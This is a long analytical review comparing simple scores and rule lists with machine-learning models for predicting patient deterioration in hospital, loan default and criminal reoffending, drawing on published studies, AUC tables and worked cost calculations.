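Companies sell more elaborate scores that a computer calculates from the medical record. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Edelson, Churpek and colleagues compared three of these scores with NEWS on 362,926 hospital stays at seven sites in the north-eastern United States. They counted patients as deteriorating if they died on the ward or moved from it to intensive care, which happened in 16,693 stays. To make the comparison fair, they set each score's lower threshold to match the sensitivity of NEWS at five points and its upper threshold to match the specificity of NEWS at seven.

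| Score | AUC | Lower threshold: stays flagged | Lower threshold: deteriorations caught | Upper threshold: stays flagged | Upper threshold: deteriorations caught | Upper threshold: median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 20.3% | 83.8% | 12.9% | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 31.8% | 84.2% | 14.2% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 21.0% | 70.7% | 8.0% | 47.5% | 0 hours |
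| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 33.5% | 82.0% | 10.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |

(The median warning counts a missed deterioration as zero hours, so a score that misses more than half of them gets a zero.)

One commercial score, the gradient-boosted model eCART, clearly beat NEWS. Another tied with NEWS on AUC, and a third did worse. At the lower threshold, eCART detected 66 fewer deteriorations than NEWS but raised 41% fewer false alarms. At the upper threshold, it detected 1,473 more deteriorations while flagging fewer patients.

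The Epic Deterioration Index did worst of the four, although *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) reports that hundreds of hospitals use it. The result shows that a hospital can pay for a score whose workings are unpublished and get worse warnings than a nurse could produce with a chart. It is weak evidence against complicated models, though, because outsiders can't tell from published documents how complicated the index is. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* notes that Epic has not published its structure or parameters. Yale New Haven Health (2024), which runs the hospitals in the comparison, described eCART as the only one of the tested scores to use advanced machine learning.

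Even that finding may not hold everywhere. Edelson and colleagues mention two earlier studies, at Michigan and Vanderbilt, in which the Epic index appeared to beat NEWS. The Vanderbilt researchers counted calls to the hospital's rapid response team as deteriorations. Edelson and colleagues suggest this may have favoured the Epic index, since clinicians who could see its score may have called the team because of it.

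### How much of eCART's lead comes from the trees?

Most of the evidence for eCART comes from its developers, some of whom co-wrote the Yale comparison. That paper also lists an affiliation with AgileMD, the company that obtained regulatory clearance for the score. The comparison gave eCART a small advantage because the researchers calculated its scores afterwards from cleaned-up records, while the Rothman and Epic scores had run live. This probably explains little of eCART's lead. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) calculated eCART both ways for the same patients and found an AUC of 0.817 live and 0.825 retrospectively. That difference of 0.008 is much smaller than eCART's 0.066 lead over NEWS at Yale.

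Churpek and colleagues also tested the score on 1.8 million earlier admissions to 21 hospitals that had played no part in building it. The boosted trees had an AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.775 for an older version of eCART that used logistic regression and 0.766 for NEWS, which is computed by hand. On 205,946 later admissions, the figures were 0.828, 0.768 and 0.767. The trees led both simpler models by 0.06 to 0.07, while the regression barely improved on NEWS. Given the number of patients and the use of outside hospitals, this is strong evidence that the simpler models did not match the trees.

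The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the trees. The new version has 97 inputs, including trends over time, and was trained on more recent patients. Churpek and colleagues say that any of these changes could explain the improvement. Two of its most important inputs are the patient's highest breathing rate and lowest systolic blood pressure in the past 24 hours, neither of which is in any of the other scores in the Yale comparison. A regression could use both, and so could a points score, since a nurse can read them off the chart. Neither study compared eCART with a regression or additive model built on the same 97 inputs. But Churpek and colleagues cite earlier work, some of it their own, in which boosted trees beat regression at this task, so the trees probably explain part of the improvement.

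The results also varied between health systems. In the largest of the three, the old regression had an AUC of 0.812 on the earlier admissions and the new trees had 0.807. On later admissions to the same system, the trees had an AUC of 0.817 and the regression had 0.774.

### A tie on average, a win for the sickest

Results were much less favourable to machine learning in *Complex models, marginal benefits*, a Danish study of 2.16 million admissions at 15 hospitals. The study compared ways of predicting death within 24 hours. Its largest model applied boosted trees to vital signs, laboratory results and numbers that a language model had derived from each patient's medical history. The study compared this model with NEWS and two shorter scores. NEWS-Light leaves out blood pressure and temperature, and DEWS adds age and sex to NEWS-Light.

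| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.932 |
| DEWS | 0.908 |
| NEWS | 0.902 |
| NEWS-Light | 0.879 |

The trees put 31% fewer pairs in the wrong order than NEWS did, but their net benefit was higher by at most 1.8 correctly identified deaths per 10,000 patients. NEWS-Light, which leaves out blood pressure and temperature, lowered net benefit by about the same amount, at most 1.7 per 10,000. The researchers consider both differences marginal. They estimate that NEWS-Light would save about three minutes of measurement per patient encounter, or the equivalent of 98 full-time jobs a year.

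A figure per 10,000 patients always looks small when the outcome is rare, and few patients on a ward die within the next day. If the 1.8 applies to each admission, it comes to about 390 more deaths correctly predicted over five years, net of false alarms. Doctors could not have prevented all of those deaths, and perhaps not most. But the model might also cost little to run, since it uses data the hospitals already record.

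The results also differ widely between groups of patients, which the average does not show. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the version of the study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* breaks them down by NEWS score. The trees added 0.9 correct identifications per 10,000 among patients with scores of zero to four, and 78.1 per 10,000, or one for every 128 patients, among those with seven or more. Dropping blood pressure and temperature reduced correct identifications by only 0.1 per 10,000 in the low-scoring group but by 60.2 in the high-scoring one.

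This is partly unsurprising, because deaths are much more common among patients with high scores and NEWS can do little to rank patients it has already placed near the top. Still, the result suggests a practical compromise. Yesil recommends using a simple score for everyone and running the larger model only on patients whose simple score is high. For the low-scoring majority, even NEWS-Light matches the trees within any reasonable margin.

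Better warnings save lives only if someone acts on them in time, and there is little good evidence on whether this happens. Gallo and colleagues cite a systematic review that found only one individually randomised trial of an early warning score, and the score made no significant difference to transfers to intensive care. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) describes a study of a system that automatically called the rapid response team. The automatic calls were associated with fewer deaths in hospital and more visits by the team. A hospital could set up NEWS to make the same calls, so the result may be due more to the automation than to the model.

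### Foundation models on surgical and biomedical data

Tabular foundation models, which lead the general benchmarks, have had few clinical tests. *Precision vs recall in surgical AI* (Cui, He and colleagues, 2026) tested TabPFN on six prediction tasks from hospitals in California and South Korea, each with 375 to 17,312 patients. TabPFN had the highest AUC on all six. Its AUC was 0.882 for deaths in hospital and 0.861 for admissions to intensive care among older surgical patients, but only 0.649 for dangerously slow breathing after surgery.

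The comparison is biased toward TabPFN because the researchers left logistic regression, boosted trees and the other competitors on their default settings. TabPFN has the advantage of needing no tuning, but a hospital choosing a model would tune the others. Some of the test sets were also tiny, the smallest having 75 patients in each random split of the data.

Cui and colleagues warn that TabPFN misses too many cases when the outcome is uncommon. On the slow-breathing task it caught 2.3% of cases, while logistic regression caught 57.5%. TabPFN's low rate is mostly due to the threshold, because the researchers flagged a patient only if the predicted risk was above 50%. When about 20% of patients have the outcome, a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.649 will rarely predict a risk that high. A hospital would choose a lower threshold, and TabPFN would then catch many more cases. Its poor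 calibration when predicting hospital deaths is more serious, because choosing a sensible threshold requires accurate risk estimates.

*TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) is a broader test, covering 23 models and 94 datasets from health records to genetics and drug discovery. Foundation models did best as a group, but their lead depended on the type of data, and boosted trees and tuned neural networks remained competitive. Many of these datasets have far more columns than a typical patient record, so the ranking may not hold for everyday risk prediction.

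### Better data or a better model?

Hu and colleagues argue that hospitals would gain more from improving their data than from switching models. They describe a typical clinical table as having a small to moderate number of patients, few inputs, a yes-or-no outcome and a lot of noise from errors, gaps and inconsistent measurement. They want funders to pay for common definitions, careful curation and new kinds of input, such as readings from wearable devices.

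The evidence mostly suggests that a model's inputs limit how well it predicts. *Practical Limits of Preoperative Registry-based Risk Prediction After Bariatric Surgery* (Monshizadeh, Rezvani and colleagues, 2026) used a national registry to predict complications of weight-loss surgery. Logistic regression and boosted trees both gave limited predictions for individual patients, and neither showed a meaningful net benefit for rare complications such as leaks. The researchers concluded that better predictions would probably require more information from around the time of surgery. In Denmark, adding just age and sex to NEWS-Light closed 55% of the performance gap between it and the boosted trees tested there.

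However, Hu and colleagues wrote a viewpoint article and report no experiment that improves the data while keeping the model fixed. They also say that machine learning does better than regression when measurements are clean, there are many inputs and readings are taken over time. A hospital that took their advice could therefore end up with data on which regression no longer matches machine learning. Something like this may already have happened with eCART, which added both trends over time and boosted trees in the same revision.

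## How often do simple models match in credit scoring?

A carefully built points table has matched opaque models on some lending data, but an ordinary logistic regression usually performs worse than they do, often by enough to matter to a large lender. *Deep Learning for Credit Scoring*, by Gunnarsson, vanden Broucke and colleagues, reports that lenders have scored borrowers statistically since 1941 and that logistic regression remains their most common method.

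### How a scorecard works

Lenders traditionally turn the regression into a table of points called a scorecard. An analyst first cuts each variable into ranges, or bins. This lets the estimated risk change sharply over one part of the scale and hardly at all over another, and missing values can have their own bin. A logistic regression then gives each bin a weight, and the analyst rescales the weights into whole-number points.

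*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) lists the weights for one such variable, an outside estimate of the borrower's risk in which higher numbers mean lower risk. The last column below converts these weights to points, with 20 extra points doubling the odds of repayment. One unit of weight therefore equals 20 / ln 2 = 28.9 points, and the riskiest bin gets zero.

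| Outside risk estimate | Weight towards default | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Below 64 | 1.80 | 0 |
| 64 to 70 | 1.02 | 23 |
| 71 to 75 | 0.27 | 44 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.33 | 61 |
| 81 or above | −1.09 | 83 |

The lender adds up an applicant's points for all the variables and approves anyone above a cut-off. Bins are crude at the edges, since moving from 70 to 71 adds 21 points and roughly doubles the predicted odds of repayment, while moving from 71 to 75 adds none.

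Analysts often use weight of evidence to simplify variables that have many categories. It replaces each category with the logarithm of its odds of repayment. If 90 of 100 renters repaid, "renter" becomes ln(90/10) = 2.20, and if 95 of 100 owners repaid, "owner" becomes ln(95/5) = 2.94. The regression then has only one weight for housing.

A scorecard is usually longer than the short rules nurses use, but anyone can still work out a score by hand. The scorecard is an additive model whose curves are step functions.

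### The FICO challenge

FICO, the American credit-scoring company, ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge in 2018. It gave researchers a dataset and asked for a model of default risk, with explanations of the whole model and of individual predictions (*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, 2018). The premise was that an accurate model would be a black box and would need to be explained afterwards. Chen, Rudin and four colleagues instead entered a model that people could read directly.

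The data covered about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a line of credit against their homes. Each record had 23 facts from credit bureau files, and the outcome was whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. About half did, so these were unusually risky borrowers.

Chen and colleagues sorted the 23 facts into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. For each group, they built a small scorecard that estimates the probability of default. A second regression weights the ten probabilities and combines them into one. They constrained the weights so that, for example, a longer credit history could never raise the predicted risk. For one applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, late payments and length of credit history contributed most. A loan officer can check which facts in each of these groups were responsible, which helps when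 the lender must explain a refusal.

The table shows AUCs from their tests, with the original variables and with the same variables cut into bins.

| Model | Original variables | Binned variables |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | not applicable | 0.806 |
| Single scorecard with the same constraints | not applicable | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | 0.782 | 0.800 |
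| Best neural network | 0.764 | 0.800 |
| Single decision tree | 0.757 | 0.771 |
| Random forest | 0.744 | 0.757 |

The two-layer model scored highest, but its lead over XGBoost and the best neural network is too small to mean much, because scores varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between test samples. The single scorecard did equally well, so the second layer mainly makes the model easier to read.

Binning mattered more than the choice of model. It raised the regression's AUC by 0.030, enough to match XGBoost. Part of that gain may come from how binning handles missing values, which FICO recorded as −7, −8 and −9. A plain regression would treat these codes as ordinary low numbers, while bins keep them separate.

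The result is good evidence that FICO's premise was wrong for its own data, and the company gave the entry a special award. It is weaker evidence about lending in general, because it comes from one dataset and the model's designers ran the tests. XGBoost also gained 0.018 from binning, although boosted trees choose their own cut-points, so the researchers may not have tuned the original version well. One of the 23 facts was the outside risk estimate, which already combines several signs of risk, so some of the complicated work may have been done before the contest began.

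### Larger comparisons

Tests on many datasets are less favourable to regression. Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues compared 41 methods, including ensembles such as random forests, in *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (2015). In an early draft with seven datasets, an ensemble had the highest AUC on six, and logistic regression had the highest on the seventh, which had only 690 loans. The published study recommended testing new methods against random forests instead of regression.

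Gunnarsson and colleagues then tested deep learning on ten datasets with 690 to 150,000 loans each. Among ten methods, XGBoost had the best average rank for AUC, at 2.4, and regression ranked 4.1. The researchers estimated a 58% probability that XGBoost's AUC is more than 0.01 higher than regression's, and a 40% probability that the two are within 0.01 of each other. Neural networks with one hidden layer ranked 3.1 on average and those with five ranked 5.8, so extra depth didn't help. Single decision trees, the closest method to a short rule, ranked 6.7.

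Some gaps were much larger than the average. On 5,960 home-equity loans, from a different source than the FICO data, the ensembles performed far better than regression. Gunnarsson and colleagues suggest that regression missed curved effects or the combined effects of variables. BeyondArena's home-equity table showed a similarly large gap.

The most recent benchmark adds tabular foundation models. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets, each with 1,000 to 532,428 loans. They also cut nine large datasets to 750 loans each and removed defaulters from six datasets until only 0.25% of the remaining borrowers had defaulted. CatBoost is another version of gradient-boosted trees.

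| Model | AUC, all 14 datasets | AUC with 750 loans | AUC with 0.25% defaulting | Average predicted default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 0.764 | 0.700 | 0.718 | 1.4 points too low |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 0.677 | 0.683 | 1.3 points too high |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.1 points too low |

TabPFN-3 beat regression on all 14 datasets and CatBoost on 13. Regression nearly matched CatBoost when there were only 750 loans and beat it when defaults were very rare, but TabPFN-3 did better than regression in both tests. Regression was the best of the three at predicting the overall default rate, which matters to a bank that uses the predictions to decide how much money to set aside for losses. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on every dataset, although a bank could probably correct this by recalibrating it.

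However, the regression in this benchmark was not a scorecard. Baesens and colleagues put the numerical variables on a common scale but describe no binning. If binning added 0.030, as it did on the FICO data, regression would reach 0.745, close to CatBoost and about 0.02 behind TabPFN-3. The gain could be smaller, especially on data without FICO's missing-value codes. But the 33 methods also included no additive model, such as an EBM, which in 2025 nearly matched the best model on TabArena's credit card data. The benchmark therefore shows that a plain regression loses, but it doesn't show how much a good scorecard would lose by.

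Foundation models don't always outperform standard methods either. *Are Foundation Models Useful for Bankruptcy Prediction?* (2025) tested them on companies instead of consumers. At the longest of five forecasting horizons, TabPFN had an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for standard machine-learning methods. LLMs did worst, and their predicted risks clustered around a few values such as 0.1 and 0.7, which makes the predictions hard to use for pricing loans.

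### What a small gain is worth

Gunnarsson and Baesens both treat two models as practically equivalent if their AUCs are within 0.01 of each other. That margin may be too wide for a large lender, which makes the same decision many thousands of times and loses money on each mistake.

Suppose 100,000 people apply for loans of $10,000, and 10,000 of them would default. The lender approves the safest 70,000 and loses $5,000 on each default. To turn an AUC into a number of defaults, assume that a model's risk scores follow one bell curve among people who would repay and another of the same width among people who would default. The AUC then determines d, the distance between the two curves. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x:

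AUC = Φ(d / √2)

For CatBoost's AUC of 0.750, d is 0.95. The lender needs a cut-off t that approves 70% of applicants:

0.9 × Φ(t) + 0.1 × Φ(t − d) = 0.7

This gives t = 0.63. The share of future defaulters below the cut-off is Φ(0.63 − 0.95) = 0.37, so about 3,740 of them get loans. The table shows the same calculation for the other two AUCs in the 2026 benchmark.

| Model | AUC | Defaults among 70,000 loans | Losses |
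|---|---|---|---|
| Random approval | 0.500 | 7,000 | $35.0 million |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 4,250 | $21.3 million |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 3,740 | $18.7 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 3,530 | $17.6 million |

Switching from CatBoost to TabPFN-3 raises the AUC by only 0.014, but the lender would avoid about 210 defaults and save about $1 million. It could instead keep the number of defaults the same and approve about 1,800 more people. Each 0.01 of AUC is worth roughly 150 defaults, or $750,000, so a better model could easily pay for itself even if its lead would count as a tie on the benchmarks. A credit union with 2,000 applicants would avoid only about four defaults by switching. The saving of about $21,000 might not cover the cost of checking and maintaining the new model, so the two models could reasonably count as a match for the credit union.

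Gunnarsson and colleagues also estimated profit directly, and put the probability that XGBoost and regression are practically equivalent at 66%. They counted the two as equivalent if their profits differed by less than 0.001, apparently as a fraction of the amount lent. On $1 billion of loans, that would be $1 million, so a gain within this margin could still matter to a large lender.

Actual savings could differ from those in the example. A higher AUC saves no money if it comes from reordering applicants whom the lender would reject anyway. Lenders also see repayment only for applicants they approved, so a model's AUC on past borrowers may not hold for everyone who applies.

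### Models trained on payment histories

Most of the benchmark datasets describe each borrower with a few dozen facts. Some financial companies now train models on the raw record of customers' payments instead. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, built by Revolut, a digital bank. According to *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on lending to businesses, Revolut trained PRAGMA on 24 billion events in the accounts of 26 million customers, and the model's largest version has a billion parameters.

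During training, the network learns to fill in hidden details in customers' histories. It can then condense any customer's history into a list of numbers, which a linear model can use to predict default. The linear model is as simple as a scorecard, but nobody can say what the numbers mean.

Revolut claims that its own model, PRAGMA, performs better than alternatives at several tasks, including credit scoring. Baesens and colleagues note that the reported gains are relative improvements on internal tasks. *CADENCE* points to a modest gain in predicting whether a subscription payment will recur the next month. Performance on that task barely changed as the model grew a hundredfold. Visa and the Brazilian digital bank Nubank have trained models similar to PRAGMA on their customers' transactions.

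As with eCART, a large gain could come from the inputs rather than the model, because payment histories contain information that credit files lack. A fairer test would compare PRAGMA with a scorecard that uses a few summaries of the same payments, such as the average balance and the number of days overdrawn.

### Thin credit files

Missing information limits every model, and it affects some groups more than others. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) studies how accurately credit scores measure borrowers' risk. It estimates that the standard deviation of the noise in the scores is about twice as large for minority consumers as for others. Scores are also noisier for people on low incomes.

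Suppose true creditworthiness has a standard deviation of 1 in each of two groups, but the noise in their credit scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first group and 1 in the second. True differences between people then account for 80% of the variation in scores in the first group (1 / (1 + 0.25)), but only 50% in the second (1 / (1 + 1)). A lender using these scores would turn down more people who would have repaid in the second group, and approve more who go on to default.

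Blattner and Nelson attribute the extra noise mainly to the credit files rather than the scoring algorithms. They estimate that this noise accounts for roughly half of the disparities in access to credit between the groups. These figures come from an economic model of lending and depend on its assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible. A lender can learn much less from a file with one recent credit card than from one with 15 years of loans, however sophisticated its model.

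The strong results for foundation models on small datasets don't solve the problem of thin files. Baesens and colleagues reduced the number of past borrowers a model could learn from, whereas a thin file has too little information about the applicant. Payment histories might help, because someone who has never borrowed may still have years of wage and rent payments in their bank records. Without such data, lenders may reject people for having thin files, which gives them less chance to build a credit history.

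## How often do short rules match in criminal justice?

Short rules match COMPAS, the best-known commercial risk score in American courts, at predicting who will face new charges. But COMPAS may be a fairly simple model itself. On a much larger dataset, a short points-based score had an AUC about five points lower than that of boosted trees, while regressions and additive models came much closer.

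### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) starts from 137 questions about a defendant's record, family, friends and finances, and gives scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of any new offence and of a violent one. Courts had used it on more than a million people by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Its owner, Equivant, keeps the formula secret, but in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the scores and criminal records of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica wanted to show racial bias, and researchers have since also used the data to check accuracy.

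Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with people with no known expertise. They took 1,000 defendants from the file and described each in a few sentences covering seven facts: age, sex, the type and severity of the charge, adult convictions, and two kinds of juvenile charge. Each of 400 online workers read 50 descriptions and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years.

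The average worker was right 62% of the time. When the researchers pooled the 20 answers about each defendant, the crowd was right 67% of the time and COMPAS 65.2%, which is not a significant difference. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that a logistic regression on the same seven facts reached 66.6%. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports that a regression on only age and the number of previous convictions reached 67%. All of these figures are unimpressive, since about 48% of the 1,000 defendants reoffended by the study's measure and predicting that none would reoffend would have been right 52% of the time.

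### A rule list that comes with a proof

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, had already matched COMPAS with a rule that needs no arithmetic. Their program, CORELS, searches for the best list of if-then rules and proves that no other list of the same kind is better. For 6,907 people in the Broward file, it typically produced this one:

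1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Line 1 doesn't apply to a hypothetical 22-year-old woman with two prior offences, but line 2 does, so the list predicts a new charge. If she were 23 with the same record, it would predict none. The list predicts a new charge both for a 19-year-old man with a clean record and for a man with ten prior offences.

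On people not used in training, the lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, counting a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge. When limited to age and prior offences, CORELS found an even shorter list with similar accuracy. That list predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three.

To find the best list, CORELS gives each one a cost:

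cost = share of training cases misclassified + 0.005 × number of rules

An extra rule is therefore worthwhile only if it corrects more than 0.5% of the predictions. The program had about 122 conditions to choose from, which makes 211 million possible lists of four rules alone (122 × 121 × 120 × 119). It avoids checking most of them because the first rule that fits a person settles the prediction, so later rules can't undo an earlier mistake. Every list that begins with the same few rules must cost at least this much:

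minimum cost = share of all cases those rules misclassify + 0.005 × number of those rules

Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33.5% of people, for a penalized error of 0.350. If another list's first two rules already misclassify 34.2%, every list that begins with them will have a penalized error of at least 0.352, so CORELS can discard all of those lists without examining them. It also discards rules that apply to fewer than 0.5% of people, and when several lists contain the same rules in a different order, it keeps only the best order. Once it has examined or discarded every possible list, the one with the lowest penalized error it has found must be the best. CORELS generally finds this list within seconds and finishes proving that it is the best within about ten minutes.

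The proof applies only to the training data, the chosen penalty and the 122 conditions, so another kind of model could still predict better. Angelino and colleagues tried eight other methods, including random forests, and found no significant differences in accuracy. But those methods received only 13 yes-or-no facts and mostly ran on default settings, which gave a random forest little chance to be more accurate.

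### COMPAS is secret, but it may not be large

The Broward results show that the secret COMPAS formula was no more accurate than short rules. They are weak evidence about large models, because nobody outside Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, knows how large its model is. Equivant replied to Dressel and Farid that its risk score uses only six inputs, and that most of the 137 questions assess what help a person needs. It also argued that their study confirmed COMPAS predicts well. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who say they have no ties to the company, agree in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that relatively few of the changeable factors COMPAS records, such as drug use, count towards the score.

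In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), Rudin and colleagues tried to work out the secret COMPAS formula from published scores. According to the company's documentation, the score falls linearly with age, but they plotted the lowest score at each age and found a curve. They conjecture that the general score is an additive model with nonlinear terms. If so, COMPAS is the same kind of model as a credit scorecard, and the Broward comparison is between two simple models.

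The comparison also favours the locally built rules, because CORELS and the regressions were trained on data from Broward's own defendants. COMPAS appears to have been designed for people on parole, but Broward used it before trial.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tests whether a score predicts new offences better than it predicts something it isn't meant to measure, in this case being under 25. The paper did not show that either COMPAS or a simple regression on age, sex, criminal record and current charge does so. This is partly expected because both models use age as an input, but it suggests that they share the weakness of depending heavily on youth.

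### Objections to the Broward results

Holsinger and colleagues object that Dressel and Farid made the task unusually easy for people. The workers saw only relevant facts, learned after each answer whether they were right, and earned a $5 bonus if accuracy exceeded 65%. Judges see a lot of irrelevant material and rarely find out what happened afterwards. Individual workers were also significantly less accurate than COMPAS, and only the pooled answers matched it.

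Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 people and found the objection largely correct. Under the original conditions, people were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65% and a regression using five facts 68%. But people did worse than the models on three other sets of cases. For violent crime in Broward, where only 11% of defendants were rearrested, people were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. COMPAS and the regression were both right 89% of the time, but a rule that predicts no violence from anyone would be right just as often.

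The regression ranked people by risk much better than human judgment did. In one of the other datasets, 9% of people returned to prison. The half that a regression rated riskiest included 80% of those who returned, compared with 74% for the LSI-R, a widely used checklist, and 58% for human judgment.

The Broward file also has errors. Matias Barenstein showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that ProPublica had dropped people without two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended. This raised the apparent rate of reoffending from about 36% to 45%. The mistake affects both COMPAS and the simple rules, so it probably doesn't explain why they are about equally accurate. But if the true rate is 36%, predicting "no" for everyone would be right 64% of the time, which makes accuracies of about 66% even less impressive.

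### Boosted trees in Florida and Kentucky

Studies that built large models provide better evidence about them. In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015), Zeng, Ustun and Rudin used an optimisation method to create points scores from data on people leaving prison. They report that the scores were often as accurate as the best opaque models.

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) reports a broader comparison, using data on 1,954 people from Broward County and 250,778 from Kentucky. The comparison included the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a published points score that many American courts use. The PSA gives, for example, two points to anyone aged 22 or younger and three to anyone with a case already pending. The table shows AUCs for predicting a new offence within two years.

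| Model | Florida, any offence | Florida, violent | Kentucky, any offence | Kentucky, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.655 | 0.676 | 0.759 | 0.784 |
| Logistic regression | 0.670 | 0.675 | 0.745 | 0.768 |
| EBM | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.751 | 0.777 |
| Optimised points score | 0.624 | 0.655 | 0.708 | 0.744 |
| PSA | 0.605 | 0.649 | 0.711 | 0.743 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | not reported | not tested | not tested |

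The Florida sample is too small to separate the top three models. In Kentucky the trees led on every task, but the EBM was within a point of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that readable models can predict as well as opaque ones. That fairly describes the additive models but not the short points scores, which were four to five points behind the trees in Kentucky.

The Kentucky points score for any offence is remarkably short. It gives one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and a third for at least five, counting only arrests that led to a conviction:

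probability of a new conviction = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − points))

The score predicts a risk of 12% for someone with no points and 73% for someone with three. It uses only one of the 40 facts recorded about each person. A longer additive model with 14 facts had an AUC of 0.748, so most of the gap comes from the score leaving out information that would fit in a one-page model.

Suppose a court flags the riskiest 200 of every 1,000 Kentucky defendants, and about 204 of the 1,000 will have a new conviction within two years. Under the bell-curve assumption from the loan example, the trees would flag 93 of those 204, the EBM 91 and the short score 81. Using the short score instead of the trees would therefore flag 12 more people who would not have had a new conviction. If flagged defendants are jailed, few people would call the short score a match for the trees. The two-person difference between the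 trees and the EBM is easier to accept, especially if using the EBM lets defendants see how the court arrived at their scores.

### Moving a score to another state

Wang and colleagues also trained models in one place and tested them in the other, using only the facts that both datasets record. The AUCs below are for any offence within two years.

| Model | Tested in Florida: built there | Tested in Florida: built in Kentucky | Tested in Kentucky: built there | Tested in Kentucky: built in Florida |
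|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.659 | 0.617 | 0.757 | 0.689 |
| Logistic regression | 0.669 | 0.615 | 0.739 | 0.664 |
| EBM | 0.663 | 0.612 | 0.750 | 0.704 |
| Optimised points score | 0.622 | 0.568 | 0.704 | 0.649 |

Each model lost between four and eight points, and the short score lost about as much as the trees. In Florida, a three-item score built locally did slightly better than boosted trees built in Kentucky. One reason is that the chance of a new offence peaks between ages 18 and 29 in Broward County, Florida, but in the early to mid thirties in Kentucky. The test exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the Florida data include any new charge and the Kentucky data include only convictions.

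A simple score may work better in new places if it is built on data from many jurisdictions. The PSA's designers used 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, and the PSA did as well in Kentucky as the short score built on Kentucky's own data.

### The forecasting challenge

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, ran a public contest to predict which people on parole in Georgia would reoffend. Contestants submitted 57, 55 and 60 entries for the three successive forecast years, according to the institute's *recidivism forecasting challenge results*. The accuracy measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the person reoffended, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% for everyone scores 0.25.

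Boosted trees were popular among the winners. *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model* (Circo and Wheeler, 2025) used XGBoost, and *CATBOOST Models for the Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (Guerrera and Rieksts, 2022) used CatBoost. The agency reports that the winning forecasts were much better than chance and naive models based on demographics. But it credits the improvement to both better methods and additional data from Georgia's supervision department, and a comparison with a demographics-only model can't show how much each contributed.

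Wheeler (2022), one of the contest's winners, doubts that the trees added much. In *new paper an open source replication of a winning recidivism prediction model*, Wheeler writes that machine learning needs very large datasets, and that regression comes close even with the contest's 20,000 or so rows. But at least one team reported that boosted trees did better than every regression it tried. A win also doesn't show how large the lead was.

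### Arrests are not crimes

All of these models predict what the justice system records. Police never find out about many crimes, and some people they arrest are innocent. Suppose that 40 of 100 people reoffend and police catch half of them at random. Of the 80 people with no new arrest, 20 have also reoffended. A model that compares an arrested person with one of those 20 is comparing two people who both reoffended, so it will do no better than chance:

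measured AUC = 0.75 × true AUC + 0.25 × 0.5

A model with a true AUC of 0.80 would appear to have an AUC of 0.725, and one with 0.75 would appear to have 0.688. Missing arrests would therefore make the gap between the models look a quarter smaller than it is.

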